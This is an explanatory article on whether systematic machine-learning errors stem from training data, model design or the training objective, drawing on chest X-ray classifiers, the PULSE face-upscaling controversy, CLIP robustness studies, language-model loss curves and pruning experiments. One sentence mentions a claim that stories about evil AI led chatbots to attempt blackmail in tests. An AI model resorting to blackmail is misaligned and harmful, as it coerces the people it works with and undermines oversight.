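# Training Data or Model Design: Explaining Systematic Errors in Machine Learning

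## What it means to blame the data, the design or the objective

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Developers collect cases with known answers, then run a procedure that adjusts the many numbers in a mathematical function, called a model, until its outputs closely match those answers. Such models sort photographs, estimate patients' risks and write text. Many of their errors are systematic, meaning that they recur on a recognisable kind of input rather than at random.

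When people find a systematic error, they usually blame the training data, either because the examples already contained the mistake or because they lacked the cases on which the model fails. Abeba Birhane, in the entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that "bias in, bias out" has become a well-known slogan. Others blame the model design, meaning the developer's choices of architecture, input encoding, size and optimisation method. Still others blame the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as prediction loss or reward. On this account, the developers trained the model toward the wrong goal, which can mean that they chose the wrong thing to predict.

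### One classifier, from the archive to a new hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia. The model is old, but its developers documented each step of building it, and an error could have entered at any of them.

They began with sampling. The images came from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. These hospitals see different patients. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana image came from an outpatient. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images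 and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images. A model's training distribution is the population of examples from which its training data come, including how often each kind of example occurs. For a model trained only at Mount Sinai, about a third of the X-rays in that population show pneumonia.

The Mount Sinai images had no labels, so the team marked up 405 of the radiologists' written reports by hand and fitted a text-processing program to label the rest. The program counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospital systems applied.

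The team then made its design choices. It shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, the size a ready-made network took as input, and conceded that shrinking removes findings a radiologist would value. The architecture was DenseNet-121, an image-processing network with about seven million adjustable numbers, which other researchers had already trained on everyday photographs. The optimisation method, stochastic gradient descent, changed those numbers a little at a time in whatever direction reduced the loss.

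The team's objective was that loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. A missed pneumonia adds as much loss as a false alarm made with equal confidence, though few doctors would consider the two errors equally serious.

The team then tested the model on new patients. They had set aside a fifth of the Mount Sinai and NIH patients as held-out data, meaning examples from the training distribution that were not used in training. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pneumonia image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without pneumonia. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The Mount Sinai model scored 0.802 on held-out Mount Sinai patients, 0.717 on NIH patients and 0.756 on Indiana patients, though the Indiana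 data had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the drop there could have been due to chance. The population on which people test or use a system is its deployment distribution, and any difference between that and the training distribution is a distribution shift.

Real systems can go wrong in more ways than this example shows. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) lists seven sources of harm. One is data that accurately record an unequal world. Another is use for a purpose the developers never intended, as when courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to set the length of a sentence.

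Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in stages, each with its own data and objective. The first stage, pretraining, uses a large text corpus. The later stages, together called post-training, shape the model's behaviour with examples and rewards. A chatbot's "training data" can therefore mean different things depending on the stage.

### Patterned mistakes and scattered ones

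Random errors tend to cancel out over many cases, while systematic errors accumulate, often in one direction. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 study of medical image classifiers, reports a clear example. A pneumonia model trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou was right 97.9 per cent of the time on that collection and 79.5 per cent of the time on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still caught 99.4 per cent of the pneumonias in the new images, but it also flagged about four in ten of the normal X-rays, so nearly all its mistakes were false alarms.

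Researchers call a group of inputs on which a model fails in this way an error slice. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives melanoma on darker skin as an example. The definition requires the group to be recognisable because any collection of past mistakes could otherwise count. A systematic error needs a description, such as "melanoma on darker skin", that can be used to predict further failures. Finding the description takes work. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that a single error often represents a wider pattern, and uses human reviewers to confirm which other errors belong to it.

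### Wrong data and unfamiliar data

Blaming the data can mean either of two complaints, which call for different repairs. One is that the training data contain errors. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a radiologist's report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The automatic labeller found the word "pneumonia", missed the negation and recorded the patient as having the disease. Held-out data do not expose such errors if the same program labelled them, because a model that copies the labeller's mistake is then counted as correct.

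The other complaint is that the data are sound but unlike the cases met in use. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven architectures on X-rays from a Spanish hospital and tested them on X-rays from Stanford. Every architecture had an AUC above 0.92 on the Spanish X-rays and below 0.65 on the Stanford ones. Unfamiliar images must account for some of that drop, but both collections also have machine-made labels, so both complaints apply here and the scores alone cannot separate their effects. This is roughly why Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase "data is biased", which treats a dataset as fixed and hides the decisions that produced it.

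Unfamiliarity comes in two forms, and *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, has an example of each. In the first, a model learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. This is input shift, called covariate shift in the technical literature. The frequency of different kinds of input x, written p(x), changes, but the right answer y for each input stays the same, since a cartoon cat is still a cat. In the second, a model has to supply the local name for a soft drink, and its users move from one part of the United States to another, where the same drink has a different name. This is relation shift, or concept shift, in which the right answer for a given input changes, and with it p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input.

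Moving a model from one hospital to another usually changes both the patients and the labelling standard. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker than Indiana's, and its labelling standard was looser, so the same X-ray could count as pneumonia in New York and as normal in Indiana.

The distinction also cannot be drawn for kinds of input that are missing from the training data. If the training data held no cartoons, the training distribution does not define a right answer for a cartoon, so nobody can say whether that answer has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of relation shift is ill-defined wherever the two sets of inputs do not overlap, and proposes a replacement.

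Finding a shift is also not the same as finding a cause. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers without changing any output, so the classifiers performed no worse. A monitor of those features still raised an alarm all six times.

### The best that any model could do

Some errors are not due to the data, the design or the objective. Suppose 100 patients have X-rays that look exactly alike, and 30 of them have pneumonia. No model given only the X-rays can distinguish the 30 from the other 70. The best it can do is assign each patient a 0.3 probability of pneumonia.

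A model that does this for every kind of input is the ideal predictor, the predictor with the lowest possible error on a given distribution. Statisticians call it Bayes-optimal, and they call the error it still makes irreducible. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, set out the arithmetic for squared error. Write y for the outcome (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none), p for the model's probability, p* for the ideal predictor's, and E for an average over cases. Then

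E[(y − p)²] = E[(p − p*)²] + E[(y − p*)²].

The last term is the irreducible part, which is 0.21 for the 100 patients. A model that gives each of them 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, and the extra 0.04 is its squared distance from the ideal prediction, (0.5 − 0.3)². In practice nobody knows p*, and a large total error looks the same whether the outcome is partly a matter of chance or just too complicated for the model, so many arguments about blame persist.

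Irreducible error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors diagnose pneumonia using the patient's symptoms and history as well as the X-ray. A model given all three could have a lower irreducible error.

Which predictor is ideal also depends on the distribution. On the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test images, Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital. An ideal predictor for that pool would therefore use the hospital of origin as evidence. That information would not help in Indiana, where every image comes from the same new network.

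A model can pick up the clue too. Technicians place a metal marker in the corner of the X-ray, and the marker looks different from site to site. A model trained on pooled images may therefore rely mostly on the lungs or heavily on the marker, and the two kinds of model may score about equally well on more images from the same pool. Underspecification means that many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines this at length, and *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) produced it on purpose by training sets of models that performed alike on familiar data and differently on unfamiliar data. Which of these models a developer gets depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some of the solutions that fit its data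 over others.

### Calibration

Many models attach a probability to each answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, if a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 800 should be right. If only 600 are, the model is overconfident.

Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. Gopalan and Hu note that a predictor that always predicts the average is perfectly calibrated. At Mount Sinai, such a predictor would give every X-ray a 34.2 per cent chance of pneumonia, which is correct as a frequency but useless to the doctor. Calibration, like the ideal predictor, is relative to a distribution. In Indiana, the same forecast would be too high by a factor of 34. Calibration can still help locate the cause of an error if we know which distribution it was measured on.

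### What hangs on the diagnosis

The diagnosis determines whether developers spend money on collecting data, changing the model or changing what training rewards. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her heart-attack detector misses more cases in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the detector, which improves. A co-worker whose hiring model rates women lower than men also collects many more applications from women and retrains, but his model doesn't improve, because its labels are ratings by human assessors and the new applications have the same kind of rating.

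Dive into Deep Learning describes a real start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it used blood from university students as the healthy comparison. Any competent classifier could have told the two groups apart by age, diet or hormone levels without detecting the disease. A better model would not have saved the project, and the company lost a lot of money.

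In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) show how to calculate which repair is needed when a model is less accurate for one group of people than for another. They split each group's error into parts. If the gap comes from variation between models trained on different samples, more examples should shrink it. If the average of those models is far from the ideal predictor for one group, the model class is too rigid and needs changing. If even the ideal predictor is less accurate for that group, neither remedy will help without reducing accuracy, and the developers have to measure something new about each person.

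That calculation takes the target of prediction as given, but sometimes the target itself is the fault. American health systems used a commercial risk score that predicted future medical spending to choose patients for extra care. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, the score predicted spending equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients had less access to care and so cost less at the same level of illness, which meant fewer of them got into the programme. *Toward equitable digital health* classifies this fault under the selection of input features, while *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls it label bias, a name that suggests a problem with the data. Yet the fault could arise even if the spending records were accurate. Changing the training objective to predict medical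 need more directly helped.

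## The case that training data explain systematic errors

In June 2020 a programmer posted an online demonstration of PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. A Twitter user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reports that the program also made the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez look white.

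Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, explained PULSE's result by saying that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." PULSE uses a face generator trained on FlickrFaceHQ (FFHQ), a collection of photographs mostly of white people. LeCun predicted that exactly the same system, trained on faces from Senegal, would make everyone look African. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, collected his posts and the replies to them.

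Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of AI ethics at Google, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She pointed LeCun to a tutorial she had recently given, in which, VentureBeat reported, she argued that fairness involves society as well as datasets and mathematics. The two disagreed partly because LeCun was explaining why PULSE made white faces, while Gebru was talking about harm, which also depends on who builds a system, who tests it and what people use it for. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, told The Verge it was astounding that nobody had tested PULSE on people of colour before releasing it.

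LeCun then qualified his claim, saying he had never meant that data were the only cause. He listed five: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. But he thought data had become the primary one. Engineers used to choose by hand which features of an image a system would consider, and their choices introduced bias. Modern networks have generic architectures and learn their own features from raw inputs. Choosing one standard type of network over another, he wrote, will not bias a system towards people of a certain type.

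Maxim Raginsky, another researcher in the exchange, called this a bold assertion that needs proof. Sara Hooker later published a reply arguing that model design plays a role. LeCun had made two claims, one about PULSE and one about modern machine learning in general, and researchers have since run experiments that bear on both.

### What PULSE's search added

PULSE (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) searches for a new face that would match the input picture if shrunk, rather than sharpening the picture itself. The faces come from StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic portrait. PULSE starts with a random list and adjusts it in 100 steps, each of which brings the shrunken face closer to the input. Many different faces can match equally well. In the most extreme setting, PULSE turns a 16-by-16-pixel input into a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel portrait, so nearly all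 the detail is invented.

The white faces could therefore come from StyleGAN and the photographs it was trained on, or from the way PULSE searches. After the criticism, Menon and colleagues added tests of the search to their paper. They changed the region of StyleGAN's inputs that PULSE explores. They restarted the search from many random points, in case StyleGAN could produce more faces of people of colour than PULSE was finding. Neither change seemed to have an effect. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2 per cent of Black people's photographs and 83.4 per cent of white people's, a gap they thought too small to be the main cause of the white faces. They concluded that StyleGAN itself was biased, and cited a count in which 72.6 per cent of its faces were white.

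The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed. He told The Verge that he had used the same StyleGAN with another search method and got more non-white faces from the Obama picture. He also warned against judging an algorithm by a few samples.

A year later, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) ran a better test in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. They trained a newer StyleGAN on pictures of cats and dogs so that they could set the proportions themselves. With 80 per cent dogs and 20 per cent cats in the training data, PULSE turned about 80 per cent of blurred cats into dogs and only 2 per cent of blurred dogs into cats. When they trained the generator on 80 per cent cats and left the search unchanged, PULSE turned 98 per cent of the dogs into cats and 1 per cent of the cats into dogs. Changing only the data reversed the error, which confirmed LeCun's Senegal prediction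 on a small scale.

But the error was also much larger than the imbalance in the data. Jalal and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. Suppose that 80 per cent of the pictures are dogs, and that even the most cat-like blur is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability that such a blur shows a dog is then

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

A program that always returns the most probable animal will return a dog for this blur and every other one, so a minority that makes up 20 per cent of the data never appears in the output.

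The alternative is to draw an answer at random according to the probabilities, which in this example gives a cat one time in three. Jalal and colleagues call this method posterior sampling and ran it on the same pictures. Their test set had 125 cats and 500 dogs. At the finest resolution they tried, PULSE got 101 cats and 10 dogs wrong, while posterior sampling got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong. About 5 per cent of the animals PULSE produced were cats, against 18 per cent with posterior sampling and 20 per cent in reality. So PULSE's search accounts for most of the shortfall in cats. Even with posterior sampling, though, more than half of the cats became dogs, while only about an eighth of the dogs became cats. When a blurred picture holds so little information, any method that follows the frequencies in the data will get the rarer animal wrong more often.

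Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, studied the generator without PULSE. One of them, Devin Guillory, had criticised LeCun on Twitter. The researchers had paid annotators record the perceived race of the people in 1,000 FFHQ photographs; 69 per cent were labelled white and 4 per cent Black. They also trained generators on sets of faces that were 20, 50 or 80 per cent Black and otherwise white. In every case, the racial mix of the generated faces matched that of the training photographs within the margin of error.

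Truncation, a common technique for making generated pictures more convincing, changed the racial mix of the faces. It pulls each generated face towards the average face, and raters judge the results to be better. At a strong setting, the share of Black faces from the FFHQ generator fell from 4 per cent to zero. With the training set that was 80 per cent Black, truncation instead increased the share of Black faces. LeCun was therefore right about the source and direction of PULSE's error, but the data do not account for its size, because decisions that developers make after training can remove a small minority from the output entirely.

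### Same images, with and without captions

LeCun's general claim is harder to test, because developers usually change the data and the design together when they build a new system. To test it, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image classifiers trained on the same data. It plotted each classifier's accuracy on held-out data against its accuracy on another distribution, such as photographs that different people collected. For many distribution shifts, including shifts in satellite images and wildlife photographs, the points fell close to a single line. The pattern held across architectures, optimisation settings, training times and training set sizes. A better design raised both accuracies together but seldom moved a classifier off the line. Exceptions included some artificially corrupted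 images and a set of tissue slides.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was well above the trend relating other classifiers' accuracy on the original test set to their accuracy on new images. Most classifiers of the time had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with category labels. When researchers collected a new test set by nearly the same procedure, these classifiers typically lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP lost about 6. CLIP differed from them in several ways at once. It had learned from 400 million images, drawn from a different population, and from captions instead of category labels. Its training objective, a contrastive loss, rewarded matching each image to its own caption. Its users classified images by writing prompts such as "a photo of a dog".

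Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, set out to find which difference mattered. They first needed a measure that does not reward a model merely for being accurate overall. They used effective robustness, the height of a model's dot above the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new distribution − accuracy that the line predicts.

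If ordinary classifiers that score 75 per cent on ImageNet score 63 per cent on the new test set, a model that scores 75 per cent on ImageNet and 69 per cent on the new set has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

Many people suspected that CLIP was robust because it learned from captions. Fang and colleagues tested this by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same photographs with category labels. At a given accuracy, both kinds of model were about equally robust, and neither came near CLIP's robustness. Starting from the language component of OpenAI's trained CLIP made the models more accurate but no more robust at a given accuracy.

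The team also ran the test in the other direction. They took about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP-style training was known to give good robustness, and trained a network on the images alone. To turn the network into a classifier, they labelled about 11 per cent of the images by searching the captions for category names, and discarded the rest of the text. The resulting model scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 per cent for CLIP-style training with all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, above that of models trained on ImageNet.

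Tests of possible reasons for CLIP's robustness advantage left one explanation, the population its training images came from. Varying the prompts in over a hundred experiments did not explain the advantage, and neither did training on ImageNet with contrastive losses. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images, since training on a random subset lowers accuracy without changing the usual relationship between accuracy on the standard test set and accuracy on shifted data.

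This is strong evidence, though the models in these experiments were much weaker than OpenAI's. The best one trained on the recovered captions reached only 31.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The study also does not show which property of the more varied images helped. The choice to train on captions can still matter indirectly, because it spares developers the work of giving every image a consistent label, which makes it practical to use such a varied collection.

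### Loss-to-loss curves in language models

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to language models. It compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The models were small by current standards, and the study covered only pretraining.

For each checkpoint they measured two losses. One is the validation loss, the model's average loss on general web text that it has not seen. The other is the test loss, which comes from question-answering tasks: the researchers give the model a question and measure how improbable it finds the correct answer. Each checkpoint becomes a dot, with validation loss on the horizontal axis and test loss on the vertical. As training goes on, both losses usually fall, so the dots from one training recipe trace a path down and to the left. The researchers fitted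 a curve to the path:

L_test ≈ K · (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test.

Here L_val and L_test are the two losses, and E_val and E_test are estimates of the lowest values they could reach with that training text. The numbers K and κ set the curve's scale and bend. The fit was good for nearly all the recipes and weakest for checkpoints from early in training.

Next, the researchers changed one ingredient and trained again from scratch. If the change only makes learning faster or slower, the new dots will land further along the old curve or less far along it. If they fall on a different curve, models with the same validation loss now have a different test loss, so the ingredient has changed what the model learns and not just how much. Because the researchers matched the other ingredients, they can treat the changed one as the cause. A correlation between data and performance across published models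 would not justify this conclusion, since those models differ in many ways.

Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from a collection shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads, had a minor effect once the researchers adjusted the losses for the different piece sizes. Replacing Llama with Mamba also had a minor effect, although Llama is a transformer, which compares each piece of text with the earlier ones, and Mamba instead carries forward a running summary. Model size, the length of text a model reads at once, and the optimisation settings had almost no effect.

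Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compare pairs of models directly. The table gives the losses of models with about 420 million parameters (adjustable numbers), each trained on about 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Lower losses are better. FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, the Pile is a mixture of sources, and C4 is a general crawl of the web. MMLU contains exam questions, and ARC-Easy contains school science questions.

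| Training text | Architecture | General text, average | Test tasks, average | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 5.27 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 5.73 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 6.07 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 5.96 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 6.34 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 6.25 |

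On MMLU, replacing FineWeb-Edu with either of the other collections more than doubles the Mamba model's loss, while replacing Mamba with Llama changes the loss by at most 0.29. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest average loss on general text but do far worse on exam questions than the FineWeb-Edu models. The training data are therefore the first place to look for the cause of that weakness.

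In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared language models' predictions for single words. They trained 18 small models, six each of three architectures, which were Mamba, Pythia (a transformer) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). Models with the same random seed were trained on the same passages in the same order. The researchers then measured the probability each model gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences from outside the training data. From the 80th training step onwards, the log probabilities from any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between architectures, so when one model gave a word a low probability, the others usually did too.

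### How faithfully models reproduce errors in their data

The experiments so far concern what the training data cover. The other complaint about the data is that they contain mistakes, and the strength of this complaint depends on how reliably a model learns those mistakes.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions about subjects such as health, law and finance that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested answered 58 per cent of them truthfully, against 94 per cent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, although they did better than smaller ones on most other language tasks. We would expect this if the models had learned the false answers from human writing, because larger models predict that writing better, including its misconceptions.

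A rival explanation was that larger models might have trouble with the way the questions were phrased. To test this, Lin and colleagues changed a few words in the questions to make matched controls that kept the same form but no longer touched on a misconception. Larger models did better on the controls, so the phrasing was not the cause. The models are long out of date, but the control remains a good way to separate a false belief in the data from a general difficulty with a kind of question. The same reasoning has been applied to behaviour, in the claim that stories about evil AI led chatbots to attempt blackmail in tests.

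TruthfulQA could not show how often each misconception appeared in the training text. Krestnikov (2026) controlled the frequency of errors exactly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematical problems and put each into the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. The errors were random in one version of the text and coherent in the other, where every false solution to a given type of problem followed the same wrong rule. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would give the correct and false solutions equal probability in both versions.

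Measuring this takes some care. Earlier studies compared the correct answer with one false answer and asked which the model found more probable. Suppose that an error can take ten forms. A model that copies frequencies gives the correct answer 50 per cent and each false form 5 per cent, so the correct answer wins easily even though the model has no leaning towards it. Krestnikov therefore added up every false answer the error generator could have produced:

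share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all forms).

Copying frequencies gives a share of 50 per cent however many forms there are.

Models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0 per cent when trained on random errors and 48.8 per cent when trained on coherent errors, or 49.3 per cent when the true and false solutions were equally long. In larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was roughly 55 to 57 per cent with random errors and about 50 per cent with coherent ones. So training filtered out some of the random mistakes, but not a consistent false rule. When the false rule supplied more than half of the solutions, the models usually favoured it. They rated the false solution more probable in 72 per cent of pairs when false solutions made up 60 per cent of the text, and in 90 per cent of pairs when they made up 80 per cent.

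Consistency also mattered in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text gave the true paragraph the higher probability slightly less than half the time.

The reason for the difference is unsettled. Krestnikov first thought that models favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description, but withdrew that account after two experiments designed to confirm it turned out to measure something else. The difference seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error from the problem. In one exception, correct answers kept a share of 55.6 per cent against a single wrong rule that altered only the first multiplication in a solution.

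Real labelling errors often resemble the coherent kind. The automatic X-ray labeller that missed a negation was following a rule, so it would mislabel similar reports the same way. Krestnikov's evidence suggests that adding more data with the same mistake would not correct the resulting error. Scattered mistakes by tired human labellers should do less damage.

### What these experiments can miss

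Most of this evidence consists of averages, which can hide the kind of error that people want explained. Suppose model A's loss is 3 points higher than model B's on one type of text, which makes up a thousandth of all texts, and the same on the rest. Their average losses then differ by only 0.003, and the two models would be indistinguishable on a loss-to-loss plot. D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification addresses this situation.

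The general finding is that architecture hardly matters, but the table above suggests that it may matter for a given task. On ARC-Easy, the Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss 0.46 higher than the Mamba model trained on the same text. That gap is twice the increase in the Llama model's loss when it is trained on the Pile instead. A pair of slightly smaller models trained on FineWeb-Edu shows a similar gap of 0.36. These are single training runs, so chance may play a part.

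The designs in these comparisons may also be too similar to show whether design matters. Llama, Mamba, Pythia and RWKV all learn to predict the next piece of text through small adjustments that reduce the same loss. If they share an inductive bias, comparing them cannot reveal its effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that common architectures may have very similar biases. They mention two possible exceptions. Some published models that use the same weights to read words and to predict them deviated from the expected curve, though nobody has confirmed that this was the reason. Other researchers found that building a model gradually from the layers of a smaller one changed how its prediction loss translated into accuracy on tasks.

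Michaelov and colleagues report an error that fits this worry. Their models, across all three architectures, gave common words more probability than the preceding four words justified, and so did models that other teams had trained on a different collection of text. The researchers suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself be the decisive influence on how such models develop. However, any large collection of English has roughly the same common words, so the data may not have varied enough to rule them out as the cause.

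Finally, how far a model gets along a curve depends heavily on design, since architecture, size and optimisation determine how low the loss falls for a given amount of computing. If an error disappears once the loss is low enough, a better design will remove it without any change to the data. Fang and colleagues likewise point out that image classifiers trained on ImageNet do better on shifted test sets simply by becoming more accurate on ImageNet.

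Design may even affect how much of an error in the data a model passes on. In a second set of Krestnikov's experiments, each problem appeared with either a true or a false solution. The share for correct answers against random errors rose from 50.2 per cent in the smallest models to 59.4 per cent in models about 25 times larger, trained on the same text. Architecture may matter too. The share for correct answers was 51.2 per cent in a 413-million-parameter model with an older design, based on GPT-2, and 56.8 per cent in models of nearly the same size with a newer design. The older design also scored lower after training on correct solutions alone, 93.8 per cent against 97.9, so part of the gap comes from the way the measure works. Krestnikov does not rule out architecture as the cause of the rest.

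## The case that model design explains them

Sara Hooker's *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), an essay she wrote while a researcher at Google Brain, makes the most direct case for blaming model design. Hooker accepts that unbalanced data lead to errors. Most real datasets contain a few common kinds of example and many rare ones, and models do worse on the rare ones. But she rejects the belief that a model adds no bias of its own.

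Developers choose a model's architecture, optimiser and training settings carefully because these affect its accuracy on test data. Hooker argues that the same choices can also affect which groups the remaining errors fall on, even if nobody is measuring that at the time. She compares training a model to building a house from a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. A developer who makes a model smaller or more private has to give something up, often accuracy on rare cases. The length of training can matter too. Models tend to learn rare and difficult cases late, so stopping early harms accuracy on those cases most.

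Hooker also thinks design is often easier to change than data. To rebalance a dataset, developers have to know in advance which characteristics matter and then label every example for them. Large image or text datasets seldom have such labels. People may find questions about their race or gender intrusive, and different datasets define racial categories differently. She adds that calling bias a data problem lets the people who build models treat it as somebody else's job. These are good reasons to look at design, but they don't show that design changes whom the errors affect. Hooker's evidence for that comes from experiments on compression and on privacy that keep the data fixed.

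### Pruning a network

Developers compress networks to run them on phones and other small devices. One method, pruning, sets most of a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to zero, starting with the smallest. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested pruning on a network that judged whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond women made up 14 per cent of the training photographs and blond men 0.85 per cent. The team trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from chance differences between training runs. Removing 95 per cent of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.73 to 93.39 per cent.

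Some groups fared worse than that average suggests. The false positive rate, the share of people with other hair colours whom the network classified as blond, rose by 49.5 per cent for men and 6.3 per cent for women. The full and pruned networks had learned from the same photographs, so pruning must have caused the uneven rise, which supports Hooker. But these are relative increases, and the rate for men was very low before pruning. The table converts the team's reported increases into actual rates, in per cent.

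| Group | False positives, full | False positives, pruned | Blonds missed, full | Blonds missed, pruned | All errors, full | All errors, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.12 | 4.38 | 19.1 | 26.8 | 7.15 | 8.91 |
| Men | 0.93 | 1.39 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 2.37 | 2.95 |
| Younger men | 0.81 | 0.85 | 60.5 | 66.0 | 2.28 | 2.46 |
| Older men | 1.12 | 2.26 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 2.50 | 3.73 |

Pruning raised the rate at which the network mislabelled men as blond by less than half a percentage point. It also made the network miss more blond people, which harmed women more than men. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both, so whether pruning harmed men or women more depends on which errors one counts. The comparison by age is more convincing, since total errors rose by 49 per cent for older men and only 8 per cent for younger men.

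The largest gap in the table existed before pruning. The full network missed 63 per cent of blond men and 19 per cent of blond women, probably because its training data included so few blond men. Pruning then added about five percentage points to the men's figure. On this evidence, the data account for most of the gap in missed blonds, and design accounts for some of the changes after pruning.

In a 2022 follow-up, Aidan Good and colleagues described a more general pattern in how pruning affects recall, the share of a class's examples that a network correctly identifies. Pruning makes recall relatively worse for classes where it was already below the network's overall accuracy and relatively better for classes where it was above. They also devised a pruning method that weakens this effect, which is the kind of repair Hooker has in mind.

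### Training with a privacy guarantee

A trained model can leak details of the examples it learned from. Differential privacy limits the leak by limiting how much any single record can affect the result. Formally, if D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, a training method M is private when, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

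Training a network under this guarantee usually involves changing the optimisation method. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the loss on that example. Private training shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, a step called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total. With a limit of 1, clipping cuts a gradient of length 3 to a third of its size and a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth. The network fits unusual examples badly, so they tend to have long gradients and lose the most influence.

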